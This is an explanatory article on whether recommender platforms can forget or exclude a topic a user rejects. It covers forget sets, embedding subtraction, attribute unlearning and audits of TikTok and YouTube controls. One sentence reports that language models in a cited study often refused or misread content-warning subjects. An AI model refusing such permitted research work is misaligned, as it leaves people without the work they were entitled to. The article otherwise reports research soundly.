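If λ is 1, the two acts cancel and the best prediction is 0.5. If engineers set λ to 9, so that a deliberate tap counts nine times as much as a finished video, the best prediction falls to 0.1. The formula doesn't determine the right value of λ, so someone has to decide how much a person's stated wish should count against what they did a minute before.

A large λ also has a drawback. Because the model uses embeddings, rejecting one fasting video also affects videos with similar embeddings. Hanna wants this for other fasting videos, but marathon training videos are close by too. If rejections are weighted heavily, she may lose some of her running videos without having rejected any of them.

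X handles the conflict differently. Its ranking model predicts the chance of a "not interested" mark, as well as of blocks, mutes and reports, and gives that mark its own weight, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the published code. Suppose a post has a 30 per cent chance of a like, which adds 0.15 to its score at the title's weight of 0.5. If it also has a 4 per cent chance of a "not interested" mark, with an invented weight of −5, it loses 0.20 and ends up below zero. A rare response can therefore outweigh a common one. Predicting "not interested" separately also lets the model represent someone like Hanna accurately, as likely to watch a fasting video and likely to regret it.

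To make such predictions, a model must train on many people's taps. Hanna's rejections can therefore change the shared weights, just as her views did. If enough people binge on diet videos and then reject them, the model can learn to predict a rejection from the next person with a similar history, and may withhold some of those videos before that person asks.

Most people rarely use the button, so platforms have also looked for other ways to learn what they want. Facebook now ranks Reels partly with a model that learns from user surveys. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, Meta reported that this led to more high-quality niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, and that likes, shares and follows went up. These are the company's own results, and they cover how well the feed matches people's interests in general, not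 what happens to a topic someone has asked to remove.

### More data than before

Hanna gives the platform something new to store whether she edits a list, types a sentence, mutes a word or taps a button. All of these controls can work without the platform deleting any of her January views. Some work better if it keeps those views, because it can use them to identify which videos she is likely to be tired of.

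The request may reveal more about Hanna than her viewing history does. Two hundred views of diet videos could come from a worried person, a nutrition student or someone who fell asleep with the app open. "Please stop showing me diet videos" narrows the possibilities considerably. If the instruction expires, or Hanna deletes it because she doesn't want the platform to store it either, the software can use her January history again as if she had never asked.

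## What would it mean to forget a topic?

"Forget everything" is easy to define. An engineer can look up Hanna's user number and list every interaction stored under it. That list is the forget set, meaning the interactions whose influence the platform has to remove:

F = H

Here *H* is her full interaction record. Some cases are awkward, such as a video a friend opened on her phone, but nobody has to decide what any video is about.

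"Forget weight loss" comes with no such list. Someone first has to supply a rule that scores each video for the topic, and a threshold above which it counts:

F = { i ∈ H : s(i) > θ }

Here *s(i)* is the topic score of the video in interaction *i*, and θ is the threshold. If either changes, the same request removes different data.

### Where does the topic end?

Suppose a model scores each of ten videos Hanna watched from 0 to 1 on how closely it relates to weight loss. A fasting diary gets 0.95, a guide to counting calories 0.9, a high-protein lunch box 0.7, a "fat-burning" interval run 0.6 and a sugar-free cheesecake 0.55. The other five, about football, running shoes and ordinary cookery, score below 0.3. The forget set contains two videos if the threshold is 0.8, but lowering it to 0.5 adds the lunch box, the interval run and the cheesecake.

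The lunch-box video belongs in the forget set if Hanna watched it because she was trying to eat less, but not if she just wanted lunch. The video is the same in both cases, so a score based on its content can't settle whether it belongs.

A badly set threshold also does more harm when a platform uses it to delete old interactions than to filter new recommendations. If the filter is too broad, Hanna misses some videos until the engineers adjust it, but the platform can't recover interactions it has deleted.

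Meta has published figures for a closely related task. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which searches a user's history for interactions that support each interest it infers. A language model judged 77.2 per cent of these matches at least broadly relevant. Meta uses the matches to check interests and find similar videos, not to delete anything. If a platform built Hanna's forget set this way, and the search returned 200 videos with the same share of relevant matches, about 46 of them would have little to do with weight loss.

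Even a perfect forget set might not stop the recommender from suggesting the topic. If the platform uses the threshold of 0.5, it removes all five videos, but Hanna's running and cookery videos remain. Their fans also tend to watch fasting videos, so the recommender can suggest fasting to her again. With the threshold of 0.8, the lunch box and fat-burning run videos also remain, and they are even stronger signs of an interest in dieting.

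Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, ran into this problem with Amazon data. In each of five runs, they simulated 12 to 14 customers asking for their interactions with hair-loss products to be forgotten. Before the deletion, 14.9 per cent of these customers had a hair-loss product among their top ten recommendations. After the researchers trained a new model from scratch without the deleted interactions, the usual standard for successful unlearning, the figure was 16.2 per cent. With so few customers, the small rise is not meaningful, but there was no sign of a fall. The new model recommended such products to only 2.8 per cent of all other customers.

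Retraining had a larger effect on guns and rifles in the sports catalogue, where the share fell from 49.8 to 29.3 per cent, still about twenty times the rate for everyone else. The customers' remaining interactions are a likely reason it stayed high, since someone who looks at rifles has probably looked at other hunting equipment too.

### Subtracting a topic from an embedding

A platform could also leave the list of videos alone and try to remove the topic from Hanna's embedding. Real embeddings contain many numbers, but this example uses only two, the first for fitness and the second for food. Hanna's embedding is p = (0.8, 0.6). The recommender scores a video by multiplying each number in her embedding by the matching number in the video's and adding the results, so a pure fitness video at (1, 0) scores 0.8.

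Diet videos involve both fitness and food. Suppose they lie in the direction c = (0.6, 0.8), which an engineer could estimate by averaging the embeddings of known diet videos and scaling the result to length 1. The part of Hanna's embedding that lies along this direction has the length

p·c = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

Subtracting that part gives her new embedding:

p′ = p − (p·c)c = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168)

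A diet video at (0.6, 0.8) now scores zero, as Hanna intended. But the fitness video also falls from 0.8 to 0.224, and a cookery video at (0, 1) falls from 0.6 to below zero, although she didn't ask to forget either topic.

This collateral loss depends on how much a video overlaps with the topic. A video with embedding *v* loses (p·c)(c·v), so one with no overlap with dieting loses nothing. Engineers could reduce the loss by subtracting only half of the topic. They could also protect fitness by removing the fitness part of *c* and subtracting only along the direction that remains, (0, 1).

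| Video | Before | Subtract all | Subtract half | Protect fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fitness (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Cookery (0, 1) | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Both of the milder versions leave diet videos ahead of cookery. Real embeddings have more dimensions, which makes topics easier to separate. But viewing patterns determine which videos lie close together, so the topics nearest to dieting are likely to be ones Hanna enjoys. The platform also has to repeat the subtraction whenever it recomputes her embedding from her history.

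Lubitzsch and colleagues measured this kind of damage in generative recommenders, which produce the code of the next item piece by piece. Similar items share parts of their codes, so making the model less likely to recommend one item can also make it less likely to recommend others. In one test, they made a model unlearn fake interactions that promoted a single beauty product. The model kept 97 per cent of the retrained model's accuracy across the whole test set but only 87 per cent on items whose codes began like the product's, so an engineer who checked only the overall figure would have missed most of the loss.

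Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, try to avoid the conflict by giving items on the unwanted topic new codes. Lubitzsch and colleagues instead add a term to the training objective that controls the total probability of an item's neighbours. The term works with either a positive or a negative weight, so someone has to choose which to use. A positive weight protects the neighbours, which makes sense after spam, because similar products shouldn't be penalised for it. A negative weight lowers the neighbours' probability too, which suits someone who wants a whole subject removed.

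For guns and rifles, the negative weight cut the share of requesting customers who still got such a recommendation from 27.6 to 11.1 per cent. It also cut the share among everyone else from 1.4 to 0.5 per cent, because the method changed weights that all customers share. Only a handful of people had asked to remove the topic, and they had asked to remove it from their own recommendations. For a personal request like Hanna's, changing her own embedding or filtering her own feed seems better.

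### Turning down a concept by name

Forgetting dieting would be simpler if the recommender had a separate number for it that engineers could set to zero. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) looked for such numbers in models trained on film ratings and song plays. They inserted a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a user's embedding as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be active at once. In one version, 1,024 numbers became 8,192, with 16 active per user. Many entries corresponded to tags such as "James Bond", although the training data contained no tags. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports similar entries for genres, popularity and trends over time.

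Adjusting these entries can change what the system recommends. When Spišák and colleagues increased the "Children" entry for someone who mostly watched classic Hollywood films, *Toy Story* appeared among the recommendations. They tested only increases and described suppressing a concept as a trivial extension.

Setting an entry to zero is trivial, but finding every entry that carries a topic may not be. When the researchers turned up the entry most specific to a topic, they could promote only a fraction of the films on it. Setting that entry to zero would presumably leave many of the other films in place. In one of the two recommenders they tested, another way of matching tags to entries failed completely because too many tags pointed to the same entries. If "dieting" and "running" shared an entry, Hanna would again lose both.

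Other researchers replace the embedding with a written profile that the user can edit. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a language model describes a person's taste from the images, sound or video of the items they chose. To test removal, the researchers had another language model cut every explicit and implicit mention of a concept and keep the rest of the profile. The recommender can then work from the edited text alone, without the old interactions. Hanna could delete a phrase about calorie counting and read what remained, but she would still have to decide whether "light meals and early-morning runs" was an implicit mention.

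Deleting words from a profile may be safer than adding an instruction to it. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to film viewers' profiles saying that the viewer didn't want a certain genre or sensitive subject. They ranked 100 films, half of which matched the unwanted topic, and calculated the chance that a random film on the topic ranked above a random film that wasn't. When a language model scored the films, this chance fell by 2.7 percentage points. When the system instead compared the profile's embedding with each film's, the chance rose by 4.7 points, so the request moved unwanted films up the ranking.

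This is probably because a sentence rejecting mysteries is still about mysteries, so its embedding is close to theirs. The study used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. A newer one would probably follow the instruction better, but a system that only measures similarity would still have the same problem. The researchers also had to cut the content warnings from 128 to 75, because language models often misunderstood them or refused to deal with them. That is awkward because sensitive subjects are among those people have most reason to exclude.

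Meta's interest list combines the two ideas. The user sees readable labels, and the software links each label to the embeddings and past interactions that it uses for recommendations. But the list shows only some of the interests in use. If Hanna removes "intermittent fasting", a related interest that she never saw may stay active.

### Hiding a trait from someone who looks

Some research on unlearning aims instead to stop anyone from inferring a personal trait from a user's embedding. *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) calls this attribute unlearning and defines success as making the trait indistinguishable to an attacker. Gender is the standard example. It usually isn't in the training data, but a model can learn it because men and women tend to choose somewhat different films. There is no "gender" interaction to delete, so even retraining from scratch doesn't remove it.

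People may want to hide several traits at once and later change their minds about which. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, handle this in two steps. First, they make a separate copy of all user embeddings for each trait and adjust it until it contains as little information about that trait as possible. A limit on how far the embeddings can move protects the quality of the recommendations. Then they blend the copies:

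U* = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₖUₖ

Here *U₁* is the copy that hides the first trait, *U₂* is the copy that hides the second, and so on. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. The second step adjusts only these weights, so hiding a new trait requires just one new copy and a new blend.

To test the result, Yu and colleagues trained an attacker on the embeddings and known traits of 80 per cent of users, then used it to predict the traits of the rest. In one test on a million film ratings, its balanced accuracy for gender, which gives each group equal weight, fell from 71 to 51 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Over three datasets and three recommenders, LEGO reduced the attackers' balanced accuracy by 24.31 per cent on average, while a standard measure of recommendation quality fell by 3.43 per cent.

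Blending protected gender slightly less well when the researchers also hid occupation. In the same film data, the attacker's accuracy for gender rose from 51 to 55 per cent. Hiding occupation alone left it at 71 per cent, so protecting one trait did almost nothing for the other.

LEGO is designed to change recommendations as little as possible, so it wouldn't give Hanna what she asked for. If a platform used it to hide dieting status, an attacker could no longer tell from Hanna's embedding whether she is dieting. But she might still get diet videos about as often as the average user, which could be often in January. A topic filter can clear her feed of diet videos, but anyone with access to her embedding could still detect the interest. Hanna needs LEGO if she worries about who might see her data, and a topic filter if the videos upset her.

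### Should a removal outlast later behaviour?

Suppose the platform has settled on a boundary and removed the topic. If Hanna then watches one fasting video to the end in April, the recommender could treat this as evidence that she has changed her mind.

Trattner distinguishes between training a profile through behaviour and correcting it deliberately. He argues that a system shouldn't treat a correction as just another signal, because the person then can't know when it will stop having an effect. He therefore wants removals to have a clear scope and duration. Seeing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A month's pause should end early only if the person deliberately changes it, not because they read a related article in the second week. A softer "show less" can keep adapting, as long as people understand that it does.

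Besides the subject, a request to forget a topic can involve the format, the source, and whether the user is searching or being shown recommendations. Trattner notes that a reader may want fewer disaster videos but still want to follow a local newspaper and find its disaster coverage through search. Hanna might exclude before-and-after clips from her recommendations but still want to look up what to eat before a long run. Because topics overlap, Trattner wants the app to explain how it has understood a request and let the user correct it.

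The case for adaptive preferences is that a stated wish can also become outdated. If Hanna starts training for a marathon in September, her February request may hide nutrition advice she now wants. A lasting exclusion also keeps the recommender from learning that her interests have changed or that the threshold was too low, because she can't respond to videos she never sees. If the rule counts sugar-free cheesecake as dieting, she could miss baking videos for years without noticing. An adaptive system would occasionally show her one and see how she reacted.

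Meta's data help to weigh the two views. Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to review the interests the system had listed for them, and the users rated about 88.5 per cent of the entries accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 29 per cent were passing interests, which an adaptive system can handle because they fade once the viewing stops. But 41 per cent came from content that people had viewed without any personal interest. That viewing misled the system, and more of it would do so again. If Hanna finishes the fasting video in April because it upsets her, an adaptive recommender could repeat the January mistake.

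For explicit removals, then, Trattner seems to be right. Ending an exclusion too early is also worse than keeping it too long. If it lasts too long, Hanna can still search for marathon nutrition or lift the exclusion, but if it ends too early, she gets the clips she asked not to see. Users may still forget an exclusion they set, but an app could respond to their later behaviour by asking about the exclusion without changing it. After several searches for marathon nutrition, for instance, it could ask Hanna whether she still wants the exclusion.

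Meta's interest list already gives explicit removals this kind of priority. According to Guo and colleagues, the system stores them separately from the interests it infers, and later inference can't overwrite them. Inferred interests may expire, but a removal stays until the user changes it.

A removed topic can still come back through gaps in the filter. The existing filter dropped videos according to which cluster, or group of similar videos, they belonged to. In a randomised test, Meta also lowered the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resembled a rejected interest. The share of rejected interests that reappeared was 11.8 per cent lower on the same day and 24.0 per cent lower at 28 days than with the filter alone. These are relative changes, so they don't show how often a rejected topic still gets through. They do suggest that the filter alone covered too little, even though the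 removal had no end date.

### Excluding a topic means remembering it

The platform can keep excluding diet videos from Hanna's feed only while it stores her request to do so. If it erased everything connecting her to dieting, it would have no reason to treat the next diet video differently from any other. Companies with do-not-call lists face the same problem, since they have to keep a person's number to avoid calling it.

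So Hanna's two wishes can conflict. Erasing all her data in March would also erase the exclusion, and keeping the exclusion requires the platform to keep a note about a subject she wanted it to forget.

Engineers can make the note less revealing, but each method has a weakness. They could store a code number in place of the words "weight loss". The software still has to match videos against that code, so anyone who can run the software can find out what the code means. They could also keep the exclusion on Hanna's phone and filter out diet videos there. But apps normally report what people watch, and if every diet video sent to her phone goes unplayed, the reason is easy to guess. A broad category such as "health and body" would reveal less about her, but it would also remove her running videos.

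The platform could avoid the note by recommending diet videos only to people who ask for them. Hanna would not need an exclusion, but the platform would have to store a request from everyone who opted in.

Removing a topic from a model's weights may leave a trace as well. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) presents a method that identifies which concepts engineers have erased from image generators, mostly by analysing the weights. Recommenders may not reveal removed topics in the same way, but altering a model doesn't guarantee that the removal stays secret.

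Deleting Hanna's 200 views but keeping the exclusion is probably a workable compromise, provided that only the feed's filter, and not the ad system, can read the exclusion. The platform would then hold one sensitive entry about her instead of 200 dated ones, and would have to keep it for as long as she wanted the exclusion to work.

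## Do the controls change what people are shown?

The controls that independent researchers have tested do change the feed, but how much varies widely. Automated accounts that kept tapping "Not interested" on TikTok and YouTube soon saw far fewer videos on the subject they were rejecting. Volunteers who used YouTube's buttons in everyday life saw a much smaller change. No outside researcher seems to have published a test of a full feed reset or an editable list of interests.

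Suppose Hanna uses one of these controls on 10 February and sees no weight-loss videos on the 11th. The videos may still return in April, which a researcher could find out by checking her feed again then. Checking her feed on either date would not show whether the platform had deleted its record of what she watched in January.

Many of these tests use automated accounts. A program opens the app, watches or skips videos according to a fixed rule, and records what the platform recommends. Two such accounts can differ in a single action, which makes it easier to tell what that action did. But programs are far more consistent than people, so some researchers collect data from volunteers instead.

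### Skipping and rejecting on TikTok

The most recent of these tests is Kaplan and colleagues' May 2026 audit of TikTok's phone app. They built up a viewing history on one account, then copied it to others by sending TikTok the same records of watched and skipped videos. In a check with cooking videos, TikTok recommended about as many to the copies as to the original, and far more than to new accounts. The researchers could then treat the copies differently and see what changed.

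In a first trial, six copies of an account shared a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos shown to each, two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them within about two seconds, and two marked them "Not interested". Out of 400 videos per pair, TikTok showed 122 cooking videos to the watchers, 64 to the skippers and 19 to the pair that used the button. The last figure was not significantly higher than the number shown to accounts without the cooking history.

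The researchers then compared the button with skipping, in five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Both reduced the number of videos on the topic over time. The button did significantly better in 10 of the 15 runs, and skipping worked about as well in the other five. The accounts that used the button watched each video on the topic before rejecting it, much as Hanna did with her fasting clips. On TikTok, at least, tapping the button seems to affect recommendations more than watching the video just beforehand.

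In the last stage, some accounts started watching the topic again while matching accounts kept skipping or rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that resumed watching was shown significantly more of the topic than its match over another 200 videos. Among accounts that had only skipped, relapses occurred in all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two sports-betting runs. Among those that had used the button, they occurred in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one sports-betting run.

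These relapses don't show that TikTok had retained information about the old interest. A new account would also get more fitness videos once it started watching them, and the final stage had no such account for comparison because its new accounts skipped everything. The results also don't show what a single lapse would do, since the accounts watched every video they recognised as on the topic. If Hanna finishes one fasting video in April, she gives TikTok a much weaker signal.

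### How fast does a feed become personal again?

A reset can't last long for someone who goes back to watching the same topics. To build the original histories, Kaplan and colleagues searched for a topic on a new account and watched 25 of the results. They then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Of these 200 videos, 89 were on the topic in the cooking run, 89 in the betting run and 76 in the fitness run. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 videos on cooking and three each on betting and fitness.

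If each watched video lasts 30 seconds, the fitness run takes less than an hour. The true shares may be higher, because the language model that labelled the videos used only text such as captions and hashtags. When the researchers compared its labels with their own, it had missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

The searches gave TikTok a stronger hint than Hanna would probably give after a reset. But in the check on copied accounts, the researchers made no searches and only watched the cooking videos that appeared in an ordinary new feed. This was also enough for TikTok to show considerably more cooking videos.

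Studies differ on which actions most affect TikTok's recommendations. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of real users' data, in which 30 to 50 per cent of recommendations were personalised and liking and following had the strongest effect. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated older tests with automated accounts, found that watching had the strongest effect, especially if the account watched a video for longer or several times. The second result may understate the effect of other actions, since TikTok's own data suggested that its recommender had ignored some of the accounts' explicit actions. Either way, Hanna can rebuild an old interest in her feed without liking or following anything.

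Some subjects may also be harder to remove from a feed than others. A Washington Post analysis of viewing histories from nearly 900 US TikTok users, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), found that mental health videos were "stickier" than many other kinds, including videos about politics, cats and Taylor Swift. Watching one brought more into the feed, and they were harder to get out afterwards. The histories can't show whether the "Not interested" button would have helped, because TikTok's archive leaves out those taps, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025).

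### Why two studies of YouTube disagree

The largest test with real users dates from 2022. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* reports that 22,722 people took part between December 2021 and June 2022, and that 6,147 of them rejected at least one video.

Mozilla randomly assigned what the new button did for each person. For some people it sent YouTube a dislike, and for others "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. For the control group it sent nothing. Mozilla then paired each rejected video with everything YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted a pair as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs, and a model trained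 on their judgements estimated the rest.

Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that is openly critical of religion), the political left or the political right. This raised the subject's share of the top ten home-page recommendations from 2–11 per cent to 20–37 per cent. Each account then used one method 40 times to try to remove the subject from its recommendations. Recommendations did not change significantly for accounts that only refreshed the page.

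The table sets the results side by side. Mozilla's figures, from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, are for the pairs that its assistants judged.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the subject's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
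| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two studies give similar figures for blocking a channel but very different ones for "Not interested". Most of that gap probably comes from how often the button was pressed. Mozilla's participants who rejected anything rejected about five videos each over nearly seven months, possibly on five different subjects. Liu and colleagues' accounts rejected the same subject up to 40 times within a few hours. Mozilla's figure is therefore closer to the effect of occasional use, while Liu and colleagues' figure reflects repeated use in a short time. If Hanna spends an evening rejecting every weight-loss video on her home page, she can reasonably hope for a larger effect than Mozilla's 11 per cent.

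The same applies to deletion. Mozilla's button removed one video from the history at a time. Liu and colleagues' accounts deleted one video for every video they had watched, which should have left nothing on the subject in their history. Alt-right and left-wing videos then disappeared from the home page, but the share of antitheist videos fell only from 32 to 24 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

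The studies also define an unwanted video differently. Mozilla's examples of bad recommendations include two clips of the same Fox News presenter, one about Justin Trudeau and the other about transgender people. Blocking the channel would stop both. Liu and colleagues counted any video from a channel on the unwanted subject. When their accounts blocked channels, almost nothing from those channels came back, but other channels on the same subject still filled 16 to 24 per cent of the home page.

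This can't be the whole explanation, because Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that blocking a channel was still the most effective control even when the analysis left out videos from the same channel. Blocked channels still appeared, but their share of later recommendations fell from 0.4 to 0.1 per cent.

Mozilla counted recommendations on the home page and in the sidebar next to a playing video, and the buttons worked less well in the sidebar. Liu and colleagues found no significant reduction in unwanted sidebar recommendations with any method. They always measured the sidebar next to the same video on the unwanted subject, and the playing video seems to affect the sidebar more than anything the user did before. So if Hanna opens one fasting video, she should expect others beside it, whatever she has rejected on the home page.

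Length of follow-up probably explains less of the difference between the studies. Liu and colleagues took their final measurement right after the 40 attempts, and an average run lasted less than six hours, so their 88 per cent result covers only the immediate reduction in unwanted videos. Mozilla tracked recommendations for more than four weeks after a rejection. Bad recommendations became rarer over time, but the effect of the buttons didn't change significantly.

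Mozilla also published one participant's timeline. In December 2021, this person removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos in the same format, including the original. The person may have watched some of these videos, which would have given YouTube a reason to keep recommending them.

It is hard to tell from either study's percentages what Hanna would notice. In Mozilla's control group, only about 2.3 per cent of all pairs were bad. If the reductions in the table held for all pairs, 1,000 later recommendations would include about 23 similar to a given rejected video without any feedback, about 20 after "Not interested" and about 13 after blocking the channel. Liu and colleagues used only five accounts per method and subject, with ten recommendations from each, so a result of 2 per cent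 means one video out of 50. "Not interested" still produced a significant fall for all four subjects, so the effect is unlikely to be chance.

YouTube disputed the standard Mozilla had applied. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that YouTube's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. That fairly describes a button attached to a single video, but it also means YouTube never intended "Not interested" to do what Hanna wants.

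### Watching something else instead

People can also try to change their feed without using the controls, by watching different videos. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues tested this in March 2021 for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021). Their automated accounts watched 40 videos promoting misinformation, such as 9/11 conspiracy theories, and then 40 videos debunking it. They ran ten accounts for each topic. Watching the debunking videos generally reduced the misinformation in recommendations and search results, though the effect differed by topic.

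Their score ran from 1, when every video promoted the misinformation, to −1, when every video debunked it. A feed of only debunking videos would get the best possible score, even though every video would still be about 9/11. If Hanna watched critics of fad diets for a fortnight, she might see fewer fasting coaches and more critics, but her feed might still be full of videos about dieting. Watching videos on a different subject may suit her better. In Liu and colleagues' test, watching politically neutral news cut the unwanted subject's share of the home page by 38 per cent on average.

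Tomlein and colleagues also came closest to an independent test of deleting a whole YouTube history. They wanted to reuse their accounts, so they checked by hand whether Google's option to delete all history cleared the personalisation. For each of a few topics, they watched five videos, deleted all history and looked at the home page, recommendations and search results. They found no carry-over. The check was small, and five videos are a much shorter history than Hanna's 200. It also covered only what YouTube recommended, not what Google still stored.

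All these YouTube results are more than four years old, and such findings can become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* repeated earlier tests three years later and found that the situation had changed significantly.

### What people know and believe

A control can only help people who know about it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and weighted the usable answers to match the age and gender mix of the wider population of users. They asked only people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations whether they had used it. Those who had used it rated how well it worked from 1 to 5.

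| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.52 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.10 |

People gave their lowest rating to the button they knew best and their highest to blocking a channel. The high rating for blocking agrees with Mozilla's results but not with Liu and colleagues' own audit. This makes sense if most people use the controls only occasionally, as Mozilla's volunteers did. A missing channel is also easier to notice than a subject that appears less often.

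Poor placement and unclear effects keep some people from using the controls. On TikTok, "Not interested" is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. Mozilla found that people given a visible button sent 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for people without it, excluding the heaviest users. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people avoided YouTube's buttons because they weren't sure what the buttons did.

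Many people who do use the controls are disappointed. One of the 2,758 people Mozilla surveyed said of unwanted videos, "Eventually it always comes back." Kaplan and colleagues cite similar complaints from TikTok users and don't think their own results refute them. A button can cause a statistically significant drop in videos on a subject and still leave far more of them than the user expected. A drop from 40 diet videos a week to 20 would be a clear success in an audit, but Hanna might well conclude that nothing had happened.

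There is much less evidence about what people think a reset does. Mozilla asked people what steps they had taken, whether their recommendations had changed and whether they felt in control. Liu and colleagues asked about individual buttons. Neither asked whether people expect a reset to delete their data or only to change their feed, and no other survey seems to have covered this.

### Controls that no outsider has tested

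There seems to be no independent test of Instagram's "Reset suggested content", TikTok's "Refresh your For You feed" or Snapchat's reset. The same is true of "Your Algorithm" on Instagram and Facebook, typed requests on Threads, TikTok's Manage Topics and keyword filters, hiding titles on Netflix and excluding music on Spotify. Kaplan and colleagues mention TikTok's refresh and keyword filters but didn't test them. So there is still no confirmation of what Romano told the Mozilla Foundation about old interests coming back after a refresh.

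Meta has published its own measurements of "Your Algorithm". Guo and colleagues report that Instagram users who added interests received a matching video later the same day for an average of 79.6 per cent of those interests. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomised test, switching off everything Meta had built to deliver added interests lowered the same-day rate by 33.5 percentage points, but a substantial share of interests still got a match.

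People liked 11.55 per cent of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90 per cent of other recommendations. But they skipped the requested videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10 per cent less time on each. A platform that judged only by viewing time might conclude that people hadn't wanted these videos.

There is less evidence on removed interests. In Guo and colleagues' test of extra down-ranking, both groups already had Meta's filter, so the test doesn't show how much difference the filter itself makes when someone removes an interest. Meta reports a success rate for adding interests but not for removing them, which is what Hanna cares about.

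Official audits have not filled these gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the public versions of the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reports covered August 2023 to June 2024, before Instagram launched its reset. Among other things, the auditors had to check whether people could choose and change a platform's recommender options.

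YouTube's auditors, from the accounting firm EY, compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the choices influenced them, but gave no figure for the size of the effect. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach. KPMG, which audited TikTok, wrote that it couldn't obtain enough evidence to determine whether changing the options had altered recommendations appropriately throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues point out that the auditors who admitted such limits reached negative conclusions while those who made unsupported claims reached positive ones, so a positive conclusion is weak evidence that a control works.

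Researchers could use Kaplan and colleagues' method of copying accounts to compare a refreshed TikTok account with a new one, as suggested earlier. They could add a third account with the same history as the refreshed account but no refresh, to see how much the refresh changed. For topic removals, Trattner wants researchers to check whether an excluded subject returns before the agreed end date, and whether "show less" reduces it compared with a suitable baseline. Hanna wants an exclusion with no end date, so testing that would take months.

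## Does a trained recommender forget when the record is deleted?

Deleting a record doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. If Hanna's app erases her 200 January views, the shared weights don't change until the platform next trains the model. Even then, the deleted views may still have some influence, depending on how the platform trains.

### One update by hand

A very small recommender is enough to see what stays behind. Every user and every video has an embedding of two numbers, which the model multiplies and adds as in the earlier diet example to predict a like. Hanna's embedding is u = (1, 0) and a fasting video's is v = (0.5, 0.5), so the model predicts 0.5. She likes the video. The prediction should have been 1, which makes the error 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, training moves the video's embedding towards hers:

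v′ = v + 0.1 × 0.5 × u = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.05, 0) = (0.55, 0.5)

Training would normally adjust Hanna's embedding as well, but this example keeps it fixed.

If the platform then deletes Hanna's account, including her embedding and the record of the like, the video's embedding stays at (0.55, 0.5). For another user, whose embedding is (0.8, 0.2), the video scored 0.50 before Hanna's like and now scores 0.54, so it may appear a little higher in that person's feed.

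The deleted like can still affect Hanna's own recommendations. If she opens a new account and her first few likes put her at (0.6, 0), the fasting video scores 0.33 for her. It would have scored 0.30 without the like she deleted from her old account. This happens even though nothing in the system links the two accounts.

### How much does one person change?

Whether a trained recommender forgets a deleted record depends mostly on how many other people have interacted with the same item. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) treats removing one of *n* training examples as changing its weight from 1/n to 0.

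Suppose a video's embedding is the average of the embeddings of everyone who liked it. Hanna is at (1, 0) and all the others are at (0.5, 0.5). The last column shows how much her like adds to the video's score for the user at (0.8, 0.2).

| People who liked the video | Its embedding | Added by Hanna's like |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.06 |
| 50 | (0.51, 0.49) | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | (0.5001, 0.4999) | 0.00006 |

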